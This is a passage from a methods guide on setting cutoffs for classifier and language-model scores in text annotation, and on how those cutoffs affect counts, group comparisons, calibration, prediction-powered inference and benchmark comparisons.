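A researcher can instead use theory to set the cutoff in advance. For example, DSM-5, the standard psychiatric manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms for a major depressive episode. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) turns this into a rule for rating depression in Reddit posts. A language model marks which of the nine symptoms a post shows, and a post with five or more counts as severe.

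The theory determined only part of the rule, because DSM-5 gives no grades for one to four symptoms. Chen divided those counts evenly between two middle categories. A cutoff also may not work for a different kind of evidence. Chen notes that strict symptom counts suit a clinical interview, in which someone asks about every symptom, while a post mentions only a few.

A median split labels half the texts positive, whatever they contain. It suits a comparison of more and less populist speeches, but not a study of which speeches are populist. In the example, 630 of the 1,000 speeches score 2 or less, so the median would fall among speeches that almost nobody would call populist.

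Heaping, where many texts share the same score, makes a median split worse. Suppose that, of 1,000 speeches, 400 score 0, 180 score 1 and 420 score higher. The median is 1, and the populist share is 60 per cent if the researcher counts the speeches that score exactly 1 as populist and 42 per cent otherwise.

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, found an extreme case of this when testing models' stated confidence. Thirty-three models each answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. A screening procedure divided each model's answers into high and low confidence, then classified the confidence as "valid" if it measurably tracked which answers were correct.

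When Cacioli split confidence scores at the median, whether a model was judged valid depended on how ties were treated. Counting answers exactly at the median as high confidence led to 31 of the 33 models being judged valid, while counting them as low confidence led to 28 being judged invalid. The scores were concentrated near the top of the scale, with the typical model giving 90 or more for 91 per cent of its answers.

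Whether a model counted as valid also depended on which fixed cutoff was used. Of the 33 models, 24 were invalid at a cutoff of 50 because almost none of their answers scored below it. Between 90 and 95, where the models' answers did divide, 28 or 29 were valid. At 100, most were invalid again. A cutoff of 50 was a poor choice for these scores even though it is the midpoint, and Cacioli could see this from the distribution of scores without any labels.

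### Cutoffs fitted on labels

Researchers usually fit a cutoff by having people label a sample, trying each cutoff on it, and keeping the one with the highest F1 or kappa. The best cutoff depends on the model. When Matveyenko and colleagues were developing their prompt with GPT-4o, a cutoff of 7 generally gave the best agreement with the human coders. They then ran the chosen prompt on a larger set of codes with 15 models, some in two reasoning settings. The best cutoff was 8 or 9 for nearly all of the models and 10 for the smallest. Models that reason before answering tended to need higher cutoffs.

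GPT-4o's best cutoff rose from 7 to 8 when the collection changed between the two rounds. A researcher who copies a cutoff of 7 from a published study assumes that their model and texts behave like the ones in that study.

The best cutoff also differs between constructs. GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.515 with a single cutoff for all codes and 0.593 with a separate cutoff for each code. The other models gained between 0.04 and 0.08 from separate cutoffs. The four best models were within 0.015 of each other when each used a single cutoff, so the choice of cutoff mattered more than the choice among these models. However, Matveyenko and colleagues picked the cutoffs on the same human labels they used to score the models, so the gains are probably somewhat overestimated.

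Larger gains are possible when the scores are far from what the researcher assumed. *Detecting Statements in Text* (Chausson and Ross, 2024) uses a natural language inference model, which is trained to judge whether one text supports another. The researcher writes a claim such as "Sea levels are not rising", and the model returns a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly each text supports it. Like a prompted language model, it needs no labelled examples of the construct.

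The best cutoff varied widely between claims. For 31 claims made by people who deny global warming, the fitted cutoffs ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. Using 0.5 for every claim gave an F1 of 0.09, while fitting a cutoff for each claim on 457 labelled texts gave 0.68. Fitting cutoffs on 277 labelled texts raised F1 from 0.07 to 0.35 for sentences about symptoms of depression. On a task about the topic and stance of tweets, where 0.5 already worked tolerably, F1 rose only from 0.47 to 0.54.

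Chausson and Ross kept the number of labels low by choosing which texts to label. Their method, probabilistic bisection, works as follows for each claim:

1. At the start, every cutoff from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. The program takes the median of this distribution and picks the text whose score is closest to it.
3. A person says whether that text makes the claim. If it does, the program gives more weight to cutoffs below the text's score. If it does not, it gives more weight to cutoffs above.
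4. The program treats each answer as right with a probability of 0.7, because texts near the boundary are hard to judge, and repeats the process with the new median.

The program used about 19 labels per climate claim on average, but for 22 of the 31 claims it ran out of texts with scores near the median before it had settled on a cutoff. To see how stable the cutoffs were, Chausson and Ross divided the climate texts into three parts and fitted the cutoffs separately on each. The highest and lowest cutoffs for the same claim differed by 0.13 on average and by as much as 0.28. For claims where the program had settled on a cutoff in all three parts, the difference was never more than 0.12.

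*The Insight-Inference Loop*, an article in *Sociological Methods & Research*, also combines natural language inference with cutoffs tuned on a few labels, and applies this approach to tweets from the 2020 United States presidential campaign.

Prevalence matching chooses a cutoff to give the right number of positive labels instead of the highest F1. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, define it using the scores in a labelled sample. If coders marked a share π of the texts as cases, the cutoff is the score that a share 1 − π of the texts fall below. Coders marked 10 per cent of the thousand speeches as populist, so 90 per cent should fall below the cutoff. With whole-number scores, a cutoff of 7 comes closest, labelling 10.5 per cent as populist.

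If the number of texts classed as positive exactly matches the number that are truly positive, the false positives and misses cancel out in the total. At a cutoff of 7 there are 45 false positives and 40 misses, so the total is 5 too high. This does not make the individual labels more accurate, but the count is close to right in collections that resemble the labelled sample.

Yeste and Rosso fix the cutoff on the labelled sample and apply it unchanged to new texts. If a later parliament gives more populist speeches, more speeches will score above 7. A rule that instead labels the top 10 per cent of every new collection as populist can't detect a change in prevalence, because it always labels the same share.

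### What fitted cutoffs do to a comparison

When a researcher fits a cutoff on gold labels, the resulting classes depend on those labels, even though the scores do not. This matters most when a study compares a method with a fitted cutoff to one that used no labels.

Chen measured how much difference this makes. In addition to the cutoffs from DSM-5, Chen fitted cutoffs for the symptom counts on 600 labelled posts. The alternative method was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons about the post and then gives the severity label itself, without any labelled data. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each error by the square of its distance from the right category. The results on 706 test posts from the first of two collections were:

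| Model | Symptom count, DSM-5 cutoffs | Symptom count, fitted cutoffs | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.340 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.423 | 0.526 | 0.504 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.395 | 0.499 | 0.462 |

Counting symptoms does better than chain-of-thought for all three models with fitted cutoffs, but worse for all three with the DSM-5 cutoffs. The model outputs are identical in the two columns, so the whole improvement comes from the 600 labels. For the two larger models, neither the lead with fitted cutoffs nor the deficit with the DSM-5 cutoffs was reliably different from zero once Chen allowed for sampling and repeated runs. On the second collection, fitting the cutoffs changed kappa by 0.015 or less.

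The fitted cutoffs for Qwen had little to do with clinical definitions. The model marked only 0.26 symptoms per post on average, and the fitting procedure placed all three cutoffs between 0.5 and 1.5 symptoms. The cutoffs with the best kappa also missed 43 to 49 of the 56 severe posts in the first collection. Severe posts were so rare that a method could miss most of them and still agree well with the gold labels overall.

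### Calibration and the best cutoff for F1

Scores are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30 per cent of the speeches given a probability of 0.3 are populist. The scores in the running example are not calibrated if they are divided by 10 and read as probabilities. Only 71 per cent of the speeches scored 9 or 10 are populist, although these scores would mean a probability of at least 0.9, and only 31 per cent of those scored 5 or 6 are. A researcher can calibrate such scores by replacing each one with the share of populist speeches at that score in a labelled sample.

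For calibrated scores there is an exact result about the cutoff that maximises F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that it is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. The reason is easier to see after rearranging the formula for F1:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (texts labelled positive + texts that really are positive)

At a cutoff of 7, F1 is 120 / (105 + 100) = 0.585. Lowering the cutoff to 5 adds 65 speeches, of which 20 are populist, so the numerator grows by 40 and the denominator by 65. Since 40 / 65 = 0.615 is higher than 0.585, F1 rises to 160 / 270 = 0.593. Lowering the cutoff to 3 adds another 200 speeches, of which 10 are populist. The ratio for this group is 20 / 200 = 0.10, so F1 drops to 180 / 470 = 0.383.

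If texts in a group have a probability p of being populist, classifying the group as populist adds an average of 2p per text to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. The best F1 in the example is 0.593, and half of that is 0.296. Speeches scored 5 or 6 have a probability of 0.308, just high enough to include, while those scored 3 or 4 have a probability of only 0.05.

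For calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. It is 0.5 for a perfect classifier and falls as the classifier gets worse. If the highest possible F1 is 0.40, the cutoff is 0.20, and a speech with that probability is labeled populist although four out of five such speeches are not.

A model that cannot tell populist speeches from others gets its best F1 score by labelling every speech populist. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned subject terms to medical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. With cutoffs chosen to maximise macro-F1, their system gave "Platypus" and a few other rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. The overall score still looked good because it was averaged over so many terms.

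The F1-maximising cutoff also makes a text's label depend on the rest of the collection. In one of Lipton and colleagues' examples, a text with a probability of 0.1 gets a positive label if it has the highest probability in its collection. In a large collection where all the other texts have a probability of 0.5, the cutoff is about one third, and the same text gets a negative label. A definition of populism would not normally change with the other speeches in the collection. The F1-maximising cutoff helps a classifier score well on a particular test set, but researchers who want a fixed standard for what counts as populist need a different rule.

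### Measures that use no cutoff

A researcher can also evaluate the scores without choosing a cutoff. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the model labels as cases. In the example, a cutoff of 5 gives a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and a cutoff of 7 gives 0.60 and 0.05.

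The area under this curve (often called AUC or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen populist speech has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-populist speech, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example gives 0.887 if we treat speeches in the same band as tied.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same way, and the area under it depends on prevalence. A model that guesses has an area equal to the prevalence, here 0.10, while the example's model has an area of about 0.51. On a balanced sample of 100 populist and 100 other speeches, the same scores would give an area of about 0.86, while the area under the ROC curve would stay at 0.887. Precision-recall areas from samples with different prevalence are therefore not comparable.

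When positive cases are rare, the ROC area can make a model's labels look more accurate than they are. In Mohammed and colleagues' test, 14.7 per cent of the videos were relevant. The best model, Qwen3.6-36B, had an ROC area of 0.819 but a precision-recall area of only 0.370, and its F1 was about 0.44. Even a small false positive rate produces many wrong labels because it applies to the much larger group of irrelevant videos.

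Neither area determines where to put the cutoff. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if scores put texts in the same order as their true probabilities, some cutoff on those scores achieves the best possible F1, but the researcher still has to find it. If a model halved all of its scores, the order of the speeches and both areas would stay the same, but only the speeches that used to score 10 would reach a cutoff of 5.

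A high ROC area is also little guide to the errors in any particular set of labels, because it averages over all cutoffs, including ones that no researcher would use, such as the cutoff of 3 that labels 37 per cent of the speeches populist. A study that reports classes needs precision and recall at its own cutoff. The area is more useful for studies that keep the scores as a ranking.

### Choosing and reporting a cutoff

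The choice of cutoff should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Mohammed and colleagues wanted models to filter videos before people reviewed them. Nobody would see a discarded video again, so they told the models to keep anything doubtful. But they then chose the cutoff by F1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised F1 from 0.328 to 0.388 and precision from 0.199 to 0.286, but cut recall from 0.935 to 0.604. The filter now missed about four in ten relevant videos instead of fewer than one in ten, which made it worse for the job they had described.

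Huotala and colleagues stated that a useful screening tool would need a recall of at least 0.95 with a precision of around 0.50. On average, no cutoff on the models' ratings came close. Setting such a requirement before looking at the results lets researchers conclude that no cutoff is good enough.

As with prompts, researchers should fit a cutoff on one labelled sample and measure its performance on another, because the best result in a sample is partly luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it. A very high cutoff assigns few texts to the class, so one lucky hit can produce a good F1. If a model's scores carry no information and the construct is present in one text in a hundred, then by their formula this risk lasts until the sample has about 9,900 labelled texts.

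When labels are scarce, researchers can divide them into several parts, fit the cutoff on all but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Mohammed and colleagues did this and kept all the videos from one search query in the same part, since having similar videos in both the fitting and test data would make the test too easy. Researchers classifying speeches could similarly keep each speaker's speeches together.

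The tuning sample should also have the same prevalence as the full collection. A balanced sample inflates precision and can lead prevalence matching to the wrong cutoff. In a sample of 100 populist and 100 other speeches, a cutoff of 5 labels 90 speeches as populist, which is close to the correct 100, so it looks like the best choice. In the full collection, the same cutoff labels 170 speeches as populist, but only 100 are.

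Even a random sample of 200 speeches, about 20 of them populist, would be too small to show reliably whether a cutoff of 5, with an F1 of 0.593, is better than a cutoff of 7, with an F1 of 0.585. When results are this close, the researcher might as well choose the cutoff that best fits the codebook's definition.

Readers can judge a cutoff better if they can see the results at other cutoffs. Huotala and colleagues plotted precision, recall and F1 at each point on their scale, which revealed the five reviews where the usual cutoff failed. Chen recommends reporting results with fixed cutoffs next to those with fitted ones, which requires no extra model runs because both use the same outputs.

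The main result should come from one cutoff that the researcher chose in advance. If the researcher tries several, a worthless score may pass the validity screen at one of them by chance. In Cacioli's tests, Google's Gemma 3 12B passed the screen at a confidence cutoff of 95, although its confidence had an ROC area of 0.505, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing.

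## What the cutoff does to counts and group comparisons

Most social scientists want to know what share of speeches are populist, or how that share differs between two parties, countries or decades, rather than whether one particular speech is populist. The simplest method, called classify and count, is to label every text and count the positive labels. Some errors cancel out in the total, but how many depends on the cutoff and on how common the construct is.

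### Errors in a single share

A model's positive labels include the true cases it finds and the other texts it flags by mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, and FPR is the false positive rate. If P is the prevalence, then on average:

counted share = TPR × P + FPR × (1 − P)

At a cutoff of 7, the model in the running example has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.05. If 10 per cent of speeches are populist, it labels 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 10.5 per cent as populist, which is close to the true share. With the same error rates, it would label 6.1 per cent as populist in a calm year when the true share is 2 per cent, and 21.5 per cent in a crisis year when the true share is 30 per cent. The labelled share is only about 3.5 times as high in the crisis year, although the true share is 15 times as high. With these error rates, the count is correct only when the prevalence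 is about 11 per cent.

For rare constructs, false positives cause most of the error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1 per cent, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of the detected violations false. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest's team therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

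### Why differences between groups shrink

Suppose a construct appears in 14 per cent of the sentences in party manifestos and 6 per cent of those in news articles, a difference of 8 points. A model finds half of the true cases in both (TPR 0.50) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sentences (FPR 0.05). The counts are:

| | True share | True cases found | False positives | Counted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
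| Manifestos | 14% | 7.0% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| News | 6% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Difference | 8 points | | | 3.6 points |

If the two groups are the same size, the overall estimate is 9.5 per cent, close to the true 10 per cent. A researcher who checked only the total would miss that more than half of the difference between the groups has disappeared.

The formula for a single share explains why. It can be rewritten as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × P. When the error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's counted share from the other's cancels the lone FPR and leaves:

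counted difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

Here the 8-point difference shrinks to 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points, which statisticians call attenuation. Random errors in a measurement such as height leave the difference between two group averages unchanged on average, because they are as likely to be too high as too low in either group. Errors in yes-or-no labels shrink the difference because a miss can only happen where the construct is present and a false positive only where it is absent. The group with more cases therefore has more misses, and the group with fewer cases has more false positives.

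The cutoff determines how much the difference shrinks. In the thousand speeches, TPR − FPR is 0.70 at a cutoff of 5, 0.55 at 7 and 0.24 at 9, so the same 8-point difference would be measured as 5.6, 4.4 or 1.9 points. The cutoff of 7 gives the most accurate total, but the cutoff of 5 preserves more of the difference.

### When error rates differ between groups

The formula assumes that the model's error rates are the same in both groups. If they differ, the counted difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that an unbiased estimate requires the model's errors to average zero within every group and every combination of the variables that the study compares.

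*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) shows how this condition can fail. Törnberg wrote pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models called the African American version toxic 9 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 showed a difference in that direction. A researcher comparing toxicity between communities that write in these two dialects would find a difference even if their members said the same things. A single accuracy score for the whole collection would not reveal this bias.

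Not every comparison has this problem. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model agreed equally well with human raters from different demographic groups. The model's error rate did not differ between groups on two datasets. On a third, it disagreed with 38 per cent of the labels from Black raters and 23 to 30 per cent of those from other ethnic groups. The study compared groups of raters, not groups of texts, so it is only indirect evidence about comparisons between parties or newspapers.

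Errors also affect group comparisons when the model assigns people to groups, for example by guessing their ethnicity from their names. Each predicted group then contains some members of the others, which pulls the group averages together. But *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) notes that with more than two groups, the bias can go in either direction.

### Nineteen values in news and manifestos

Yeste and Rosso tested how the cutoff affects totals and group differences in a real collection of texts. They used a dataset labelled with the 19 human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, personal security and concern for nature. Sixty-six trained annotators marked the passages that express a value in news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, and another 21 specialists reviewed the labels and settled disagreements (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues,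 *ValuesML*, 2026).

Yeste and Rosso worked with an English machine translation. Their classifier averaged the probabilities from three fine-tuned DeBERTa models. One took only the sentence as input, another also took scores for categories of words, and the third also took the two preceding sentences. Yeste and Rosso fitted the cutoffs on 14,904 labelled sentences and compared the resulting counts with the experts' labels on 14,569 others.

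To measure attenuation, they plotted the counted difference against the difference in the expert labels for each value and each pair of groups, then took the slope of a straight line fitted through zero. A slope of 1 means differences keep their size on average, and a slope of 0.6 means a 10-point difference comes out as 6 on average. The 19 genre differences compare manifestos with news on each value, and the 684 language differences compare every pair of the nine original languages on each value.

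| Cutoff rule | Macro-F1 | Value mentions counted, relative to experts | Slope, genre differences | Slope, language differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | 0.284 | 39% too few | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| One cutoff, tuned for macro-F1 | 0.335 | 28% too many | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| One cutoff per value, tuned for F1 | 0.338 | 30% too many | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| Prevalence-matched | 0.336 | 1% too many | 0.96 | 0.58 |

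The three tuned rules have almost the same macro-F1, but two of them overcount by more than a quarter. The cutoff that maximises F1 is low when a classifier is weak. Here, only about a fifth of the sentences used for fitting with probabilities near the macro-F1 cutoff carried the value.

Prevalence matching did well partly because the test sentences resembled the sentences used to fit the cutoffs. Yeste and Rosso also made estimates without the classifier, by assuming that each value was as common in the test sentences as in the fitting sample. The average error was 0.27 percentage points per value, compared with 0.21 with the classifier. Single languages resembled the full sample less closely, and for them the prevalence-matched total was wrong by 16.5 per cent on average and by as much as 45 per cent.

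A researcher who wants only one overall share may not need a model. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, recommend labelling a random sample of a few hundred documents from the collection and reporting the share in that sample. At every sample size in their simulation, this gave better estimates than averaging a classifier's probabilities, even though the classifier had the correct model form. Sampling from the whole collection is not possible when some of the texts do not exist yet, as in a study that will track next year's news.

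### Correct totals with wrong differences

Prevalence matching gave nearly the right total and a genre slope close to 1, but the slope was partly luck. For universalism: concern, the value in Schwartz's theory that covers equality and justice, the classifier found 55 per cent of the true cases in manifestos and 41 per cent in news. It also wrongly flagged 8.1 per cent of the other sentences in manifestos and 2.8 per cent in news. The value is more common in manifestos, so the extra positives there offset the usual shrinkage of the difference between genres.

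In an invented example with these error rates, the two effects nearly cancel. If 13 per cent of manifesto sentences and 3 per cent of news sentences express the value, the classifier would label 14.2 per cent and 3.9 per cent as expressing it. The measured difference would be 10.3 points, compared with a true difference of 10.

Every cutoff rule, however, shrank the language differences, and prevalence-matched counts shrank them by about 40 per cent. In Yeste and Rosso's study, 126 language differences were statistically significant in the expert labels. In the prevalence-matched counts, 49 per cent of these were also significant and in the same direction.

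### Averaged probabilities and adjusted counts

A researcher can avoid cutoffs by averaging the classifier's probabilities. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average gives the right total for the collection used to calibrate them. Yeste and Rosso's calibrated averages matched the experts' total to two decimal places, but shrank the genre differences to 66% of their size and the language differences to 37%.

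Calibrated probabilities are accurate on average across the whole collection, but not within each group. For example, if 30 per cent of all sentences given a probability of 0.3 express a value, but the figure is 45 per cent in manifestos and 28 per cent in news, then using 0.3 for all of them makes the average too low for manifestos and slightly too high for news. Calibrated averages also led to false findings. Of the 13 genre differences that were significant with calibrated averages, 5 were not significant in the expert labels. The confidence intervals accounted for the sampling of documents but not for systematic errors in the classifier, so they were narrow but centred on the wrong values.

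Another common remedy solves the formula for the counted share to recover the true one:

adjusted share = (counted share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the manifesto example, the adjustment recovers the true shares. The counted 11.3 per cent becomes (0.113 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 14 per cent, the counted 7.7 per cent becomes 6 per cent, and the difference is again 8 points. But on the real data, adjusted counts inflated the genre differences 2.6- to 3.9-fold, depending on the version.

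This again happens because error rates differed between genres. In the invented example of 13 and 3 per cent, the raw difference was already about right. If manifestos make up a tenth of the sentences, the TPR across both genres is about 0.46 and the FPR about 0.03. Dividing the raw difference of 10.3 points by 0.46 − 0.03 corrects for shrinkage that did not occur and raises the estimate to about 24 points.

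Measuring the rates separately in each genre removed this bias but made the estimates so noisy that they detected none of the 9 genre differences that were significant in the expert labels.

According to Card and Smith, adjusted counts should work when texts in a category look alike in every collection, so that the classifier makes errors at the same rates. This is plausible when the label comes before the text, as when an author's identity shapes how they write. Calibrated averages should work when the same text would get the same label in any collection, which is plausible when trained coders judge only the text.

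Card and Smith's experiments partly supported this. On news articles that coders had labelled for how they framed an issue, calibrated averages had the lowest average error, and adjusted counts did worse than plain counts. Adjusted counts did much better only on tweets whose category shares they had artificially changed. But Card and Smith estimated one share at a time, and Yeste and Rosso's results show that a method can get the total right while shrinking the differences between groups.

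### Prediction-powered inference

The most accurate language differences in Yeste and Rosso's study came from correcting each language with its own labelled documents. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for data from any machine-learning model. A researcher labels a random sample of a group by hand, runs the model on the sample and on all the remaining texts, and calculates:

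estimate = average model label on the remaining texts − average of (model label − human label) on the sample

The last term measures how much the model overcounts or undercounts in that group, so the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about its error rates. In the invented comparison of manifestos and news, suppose the researcher hand-labels 400 sentences from each and the model labels 10,000 more from each:

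| | Model's share, 10,000 sentences | Model's positives in sample of 400 | Human positives in sample of 400 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | 11.3% | 45 | 56 | 11.3 + 2.75 = 14.05% |
| News | 7.7% | 31 | 24 | 7.7 − 1.75 = 5.95% |

The corrected difference is 8.1 points, close to the true 8. Real samples would not match the true shares this neatly, so the researcher also needs a 95 per cent confidence interval:

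estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

n is the number of hand-labelled texts and N is the number of remaining texts. Because N is usually much larger, the interval's width depends mostly on the model's errors in the hand-labelled sample. For manifestos, the interval is ±3.3 points. The 400 human labels alone would give ±3.4, so this model barely narrows it. A better model, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, would narrow the interval to ±1.6 points, which would take nearly 1,800 human labels without a model.

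For news, the weak model makes the estimate worse. The corrected share has an interval of ±2.8 points, against ±2.3 from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the model's contribution by a number, λ:

estimate = average human label on the sample + λ × (average model label on the remaining texts − average model label on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The software chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval. For the news sentences, λ is about 0.35 and the interval is ±2.1 points, slightly narrower than with the human labels alone.

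Yeste and Rosso applied the original method to each language. They also tried a slope correction, which divides every counted difference by the attenuation slope measured on the fitting data:

| Method | Average error of language differences (points) | Clear differences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence-matched counts | 1.29 | 49% |
| Calibrated averages | 1.41 | 58% |
| Adjusted counts, prevalence-matched | 3.02 | 37% |
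| Slope correction | 1.54 | 50% |
| Each language's hand-labelled documents, no classifier | 1.34 | 74% |
| Calibrated averages with prediction-powered inference | 0.94 | 86% |

The slope correction restored the average size of the differences but enlarged the noise in small ones. With about 58 labelled documents per language, prediction-powered inference did better than the classifier or the human labels alone. With about 22, it detected 60 per cent of the clear differences, compared with 51 per cent for counts. With about 6, it did worse than counts.

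When each group has few labels, the correction is noisy. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that averaging corrections across groups gives biased results if the model's errors differ between groups. They use the other groups' labels to learn how model scores relate to human scores, then correct the result with the target group's own labels. In large samples, this method beats PPI++ only if that relationship is nonlinear.

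Correcting even one total can change the findings considerably. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a fine-tuned model to 2,977 British police incident logs, divided into 3,850 segments. People reviewed 250 of the segments, and the study used the pattern of the model's errors to correct the counts. The estimated share of incidents fell for every type of vulnerability because the model had flagged too many. The intervals stayed wide, especially for the rarer types.

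### Language-model labels as counts

The classifier in Yeste and Rosso's study was fine-tuned. They also tested Google's Gemma-2-9B, giving it labelled examples in the prompt and asking it to list the values in each sentence. It counted 86 per cent too many value mentions, or 61 per cent too many when first asked whether the sentence expressed any value at all. A version fine-tuned on the training labels counted 54 per cent too few. The lists had no probabilities, so the researchers had no cutoff to move.

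The prompted model, Gemma, also reversed the difference between manifestos and news in stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement. In the expert labels, stimulation appears in 6.9 per cent of manifesto sentences and 2.1 per cent of news sentences. With the preliminary question, Gemma found it in 1.7 per cent of manifesto sentences and 4.9 per cent of news sentences. The reversal also appeared without that question and on the sentences set aside for fitting. Adjusting the counts brought the fine-tuned version's total within 10 per cent of the correct one, but no correction made its genre differences as accurate as those from the DeBERTa classifier's counts.

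These results are weak evidence about the language models that researchers use now. Gemma was the best of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the largest that fitted on one small graphics card. Each result comes from a single run, and the prompted versions used only one set of examples.

*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested models of 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters on the same collection, without labelled examples. None beat a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and larger models were not consistently better. The study measured macro-F1 and did not compare counts, and its models date from 2024 and 2025.

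The reference labels are uncertain too. Before the specialists' review, Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.486, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. The reviewers kept only the dominant values in each sentence, so some of the apparent overcounting may come from secondary values that a reader would also see.

Each language also had its own team of annotators. The teams found a value in 30 per cent of the French and English sentences but in 86 per cent of the Hebrew ones, and part of this gap may come from their labelling habits. Prediction-powered inference would reproduce the effect of those habits along with any real differences, because it corrects each language towards its own team's labels. Comparing manifestos with news within a language avoids this problem, since the same team labelled both, but the test set contained only 56 manifestos.

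## Head-to-head tests against fine-tuned classifiers

In Yeste and Rosso's study of human values, fine-tuned classifiers gave better labels than a prompted model. Other researchers have compared the two methods on many more tasks, and studies from 2023 and 2024 reached opposite conclusions. When two researchers repeated some of the same tests in September 2026, each method still did better on about half of them.

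### How a benchmark works

A benchmark that compares the two methods usually has five steps:

1. Researchers collect texts with gold labels and divide them at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. They fine-tune a classifier on the training set. They repeat this with different settings, such as the number of passes through the texts, and keep the version that scores best on the validation set.
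3. They write a prompt that describes the categories, and sometimes revise it after checking the model's answers on labelled texts.
4. Both models label the test set, which nobody has used in the earlier steps.
5. The researchers compare both sets of labels with the gold labels, usually by macro-F1.

The result depends on choices such as how many texts the classifier learns from and how much of the codebook goes into the prompt. It also depends on how many positive cases the test set contains. A random sample of 200 speeches from a collection where 10 per cent are populist holds about 20 populist ones. If a model finds 12 of them, its estimated recall is 0.60, and the 95 per cent margin of error is:

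1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) = 0.21

The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.81. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 370 populist speeches, so the researchers would have to label about 3,700 randomly chosen speeches to find them.

Running both models on the same texts makes the comparison more precise, but 20 positive cases are still very few. Suppose the classifier finds 15 of the 20 and the prompted model finds 12. If the classifier finds four that the prompted model misses, and the prompted model finds one that the classifier misses, they disagree on only five of the 20 speeches. Five coin tosses would split four to one or more unevenly 37.5 per cent of the time.

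Benchmark builders often avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of texts from each class, as Ziems and colleagues did for most of their tasks. But a balanced test can favour the wrong method for a collection in which the construct is rare. In this invented example, the prompted model finds more of the populist speeches but also raises more false alarms:

| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 with 100 populist and 100 other speeches | F1 with 100 populist and 900 other speeches |
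|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.878 | 0.554 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.843 | 0.743 |

The prompted model scores higher than the fine-tuned classifier on the balanced test but clearly lower on the full collection. Real models can have this profile of high recall and lower precision. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 repeat 27 yes-or-no coding tasks from published social science studies. Its recall was higher than its precision on 20 of them, and the medians were 0.83 for recall and 0.65 for precision.

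### Conflicting results from 2023 and 2024

In the first large benchmark, Ziems and colleagues compared 13 prompted models with RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned separately for each task. RoBERTa beat every prompted model on 14 of the 19 tasks with reported results for both. *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) also found fine-tuned classifiers ahead, on all four of its tasks. By contrast, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) found prompted models ahead in all 11 countries it studied. In Pangakis and Wolken's tests, the better approach depended on the number of labelled texts.

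| Study | Tasks and gold labels | Fine-tuned classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziems and colleagues | 19 public benchmarks | RoBERTa-large | Classifier ahead on 14 |
| Bucher and Martini | 4 tasks on political and economic texts, coded by people | Five models, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa | Classifier ahead on 4 |
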